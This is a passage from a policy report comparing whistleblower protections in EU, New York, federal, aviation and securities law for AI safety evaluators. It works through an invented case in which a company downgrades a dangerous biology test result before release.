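The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may also go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if nobody acts on their report in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that later punishes them must prove it had other grounds.

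The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluator could argue that releasing a model on the basis of a softened test result defeats that purpose. The argument is plausible but largely untested.

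The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, write in any official EU language and exchange encrypted messages with officials. An evaluator in San Francisco could use it to send useful information, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

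The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with the pressures on evaluators. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include:

- incentives and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias
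- anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns
- reporting channels that people use and managers act on
- no retaliation, including poor performance reviews, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks

SB 53 has no equivalent to the first item, although pay is one of the main pressures on evaluators. The code's mention of performance reviews is also useful because it covers the quiet penalty that Burris found. But the code joins its examples with "and/or", so a company could arguably follow some and ignore the rest.

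### New York and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

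New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and gives individuals no right to sue. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

AI staff in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects people who report something they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, though in most cases they must try to notify the employer before going to a public body. Section 740 covers all employees and individual contractors, and it doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A product engineer who reports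 a dangerous model may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though California has the AI whistleblower law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would create similar protection nationwide. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

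Grassley's bill was still in committee in June 2026, when he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

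A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so depending on the final wording, evaluators in California could gain federal protection but lose some of their current state protection.

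### A ban on the pressure itself

All these laws help people whose employer has already punished or silenced them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress also acted against pressure on safety staff. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. Interference includes harassment and threats meant to influence a decision, and assigning these employees other duties that conflict with their certification work. The FAA must provide them with advisers, and the manufacturer may not stop them from talking to the agency.

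A similar rule for AI would make it illegal for a product executive to threaten an evaluator over a rating, even if the evaluator didn't change the rating or lose the job. It could also give evaluators a named official to call before a launch. Pressure would be hard to separate from ordinary disagreement, since some of Boeing's designers and certifying staff became hesitant even to discuss whether a design met the rules.

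Another aviation law, known as AIR21, lets employees complain to the Labor Department if they suffer retaliation for reporting suspected violations of aviation safety rules. Congress passed it in 2000 and extended it to aircraft manufacturers' staff in 2020. AIR21 cases can take many years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a complaint in 2017, and his case was still unresolved when he died in March 2024, during a week when he was giving evidence. Boeing denied retaliating against him.

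### Finance and the unhelpful report

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or violations of securities rules. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, brought one of the best-known cases under the act. He had to certify that his published research reflected his own views, but he said that leaders of the trading desk had pressed him to make it more helpful to their business. UBS fired him in 2012, soon after he told his supervisor about the pressure.

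A jury sided with Murray in 2017. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him, holding that a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the verdict a second time, over a different problem with the jury instructions, which left Murray without a secure victory thirteen years after he lost his job.

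The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added cash awards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager, as most people do first, has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley for that protection.

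### A downgraded red and no broken law

Suppose the evaluator from the invented case works in San Francisco for a large private AI company. The company's framework allows the head of safety to downgrade a red rating to amber, so the evaluator does not think any law has been broken. But the evaluator still believes the model could help someone kill hundreds of people with a biological weapon.

| Law | Would it protect the evaluator? | Why |
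|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably | Assessing this danger is the evaluator's job, and the feared harm passes the threshold of 50 people |
| California's general law | No | It requires reasonable belief in a broken law |
| New York's section 740 | Only in New York, where it probably would | Danger to public health is enough |
| RAISE Act | No | It has no whistleblower section |
| EU directive | Possibly, for someone working in the EU | The evaluator would have to argue that the release defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
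| Federal AI bill | It would if it passed | It has a danger test similar to New York's |
| AIR21 | No | It covers only aviation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No | The report does not concern fraud or securities rules |

SB 53 would protect the evaluator for taking the original result to a more senior manager or the attorney general. A court would have to decide whether 11 bad runs in 40 give reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger". Even if the evaluator thinks it only 25 per cent likely that the model is dangerous enough to cause mass deaths, that might meet the standard, because people ordinarily call something dangerous well before they expect it to kill anyone.

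The downgrade could also lead the company to break the law later. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. If the summary describes the biology tests as reassuring and leaves out the 11 runs, it may be materially misleading, which SB 53 prohibits unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The evaluator could then report a violation as well as a danger. Sarbanes-Oxley would also apply if the company were listed on the stock exchange and the evaluator reasonably believed that it was misleading investors about the tests.

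### Whether legal protection works

Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections and found that only 3.6 per cent of whistleblowers won at the first stage, a Labor Department investigation, though some others settled. Investigators and judges often decided that the employee had reported the wrong kind of misconduct or had missed a filing deadline, so how a law defines who and what it covers can matter more than its remedies.

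A whistleblower law that rarely compensates people can still help if it deters employers from dismissing them. In the earlier example about the OpenAI dismissals, fear of dismissal raised an evaluator's threshold for reporting from 16 to 24 per cent. A law that fully compensated one dismissed evaluator in ten would lower the threshold by less than one percentage point, but a law that made managers half as likely to dismiss the evaluator would lower it to about 20 per cent.

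Field evidence supports the idea that people report more when they have less to lose. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers made more workplace safety complaints after American states raised unemployment benefits. The effect on AI evaluators could be weaker, because benefits would replace a much smaller share of their income.

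Protection can also attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory game in which employers could commit fraud, employees could report it and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe something was wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones. Poor performers had a reason to lie because a report could save them from dismissal. The false reports made investigating less worthwhile for prosecutors, which weakened the deterrent against fraud. Requiring some factual support for a report reduced these problems.

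SB 53 falls between the two versions of the game because it protects reports based on reasonable belief, which an evaluator can usually support with test results. False reports may also be less of a problem among evaluators than in the game, since a colleague can repeat the tests. The stricter version would be dangerous in a company that rushes its tests, because evaluators would have too little time to gather the evidence it requires.

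### What a reward would pay for

Financial rewards seem to increase reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment in which employees could report a manager whose lawbreaking profited the firm and harmed the public. People were significantly more likely to report when they could earn money for it, and the money did not substantially weaken their other motives. Expecting the public to judge them encouraged reporting when the harm was easy to see, but discouraged it when the harm was less visible. The harm that AI evaluators fear is usually less visible, because it hasn't happened yet.

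Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied fraud at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of cases in healthcare but only 14 per cent elsewhere. The government pays many healthcare bills, so staff who report fraud can often earn a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Beri and Baker favour similar rewards for AI and report that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to gain 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, yet named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

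A share of SB 53's penalties would be too small to compensate an evaluator for being dismissed. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, while the evaluator in the shares example would forfeit $500,000 of unvested shares. Rewards based on European fines could be too large. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion and a 10 per cent reward would be €120 million, which is enough to attract exaggerated or invented claims. The EU's whistleblower directive does not provide for such rewards.

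Rewards of this kind also come too late, because they are a share of a penalty. An evaluator who persuades executives to hold a dangerous model prevents the violation and so earns no reward, while someone who waits until the company has released the model and misled the public could earn a large one. Rewards are therefore much better suited to exposing hidden conduct that is already illegal, such as publishing false test results, than to honest disputes about whether a model is ready.

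### Leaks, weak claims and lost trust

An outside channel lets an evaluator report a danger without going through managers who might soften the warning. But a detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon is itself dangerous, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. California's SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only disclosures made to the government or within the company, and by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. The attorney general must also consider trade secrets and public safety before passing a report on. These precautions are reasonable, but they leave an evaluator with no other protected way to report outside the company if the government does nothing.

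A government office can also receive more reports than it can use. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An AI office would probably get far fewer tips, because only a few companies build frontier models, but it would need specialists who could tell a serious test result from a faulty one. Without such specialists, evaluators would soon learn that reports produced no response, as staff at Commonwealth Bank did. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff and money to process tips properly, and advice for people unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

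Rewards for whistleblowers may damage trust inside the company in ways that are hard to repair. An evaluator needs researchers to talk freely about weak safeguards, and they may stop if the evaluator could earn a large payment by reporting a casual remark. Managers might then share less with the safety team, which would make dangers harder to find. Even without rewards, a company that expects its evaluators to contact the government may have its lawyers review every report first.

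The SEC has faced a similar problem with compliance officers and internal auditors, who find misconduct as part of their job. They generally cannot earn an award unless they first report the problem inside the company and wait 120 days. They can go to the SEC sooner and remain eligible if they reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. A 120-day wait before warning anyone outside would be useless if a launch were nine days away, so a similar rule for AI evaluators could apply the waiting period only to rewards, with an exception for danger to the public, and let evaluators contact the government at any time without losing protection.
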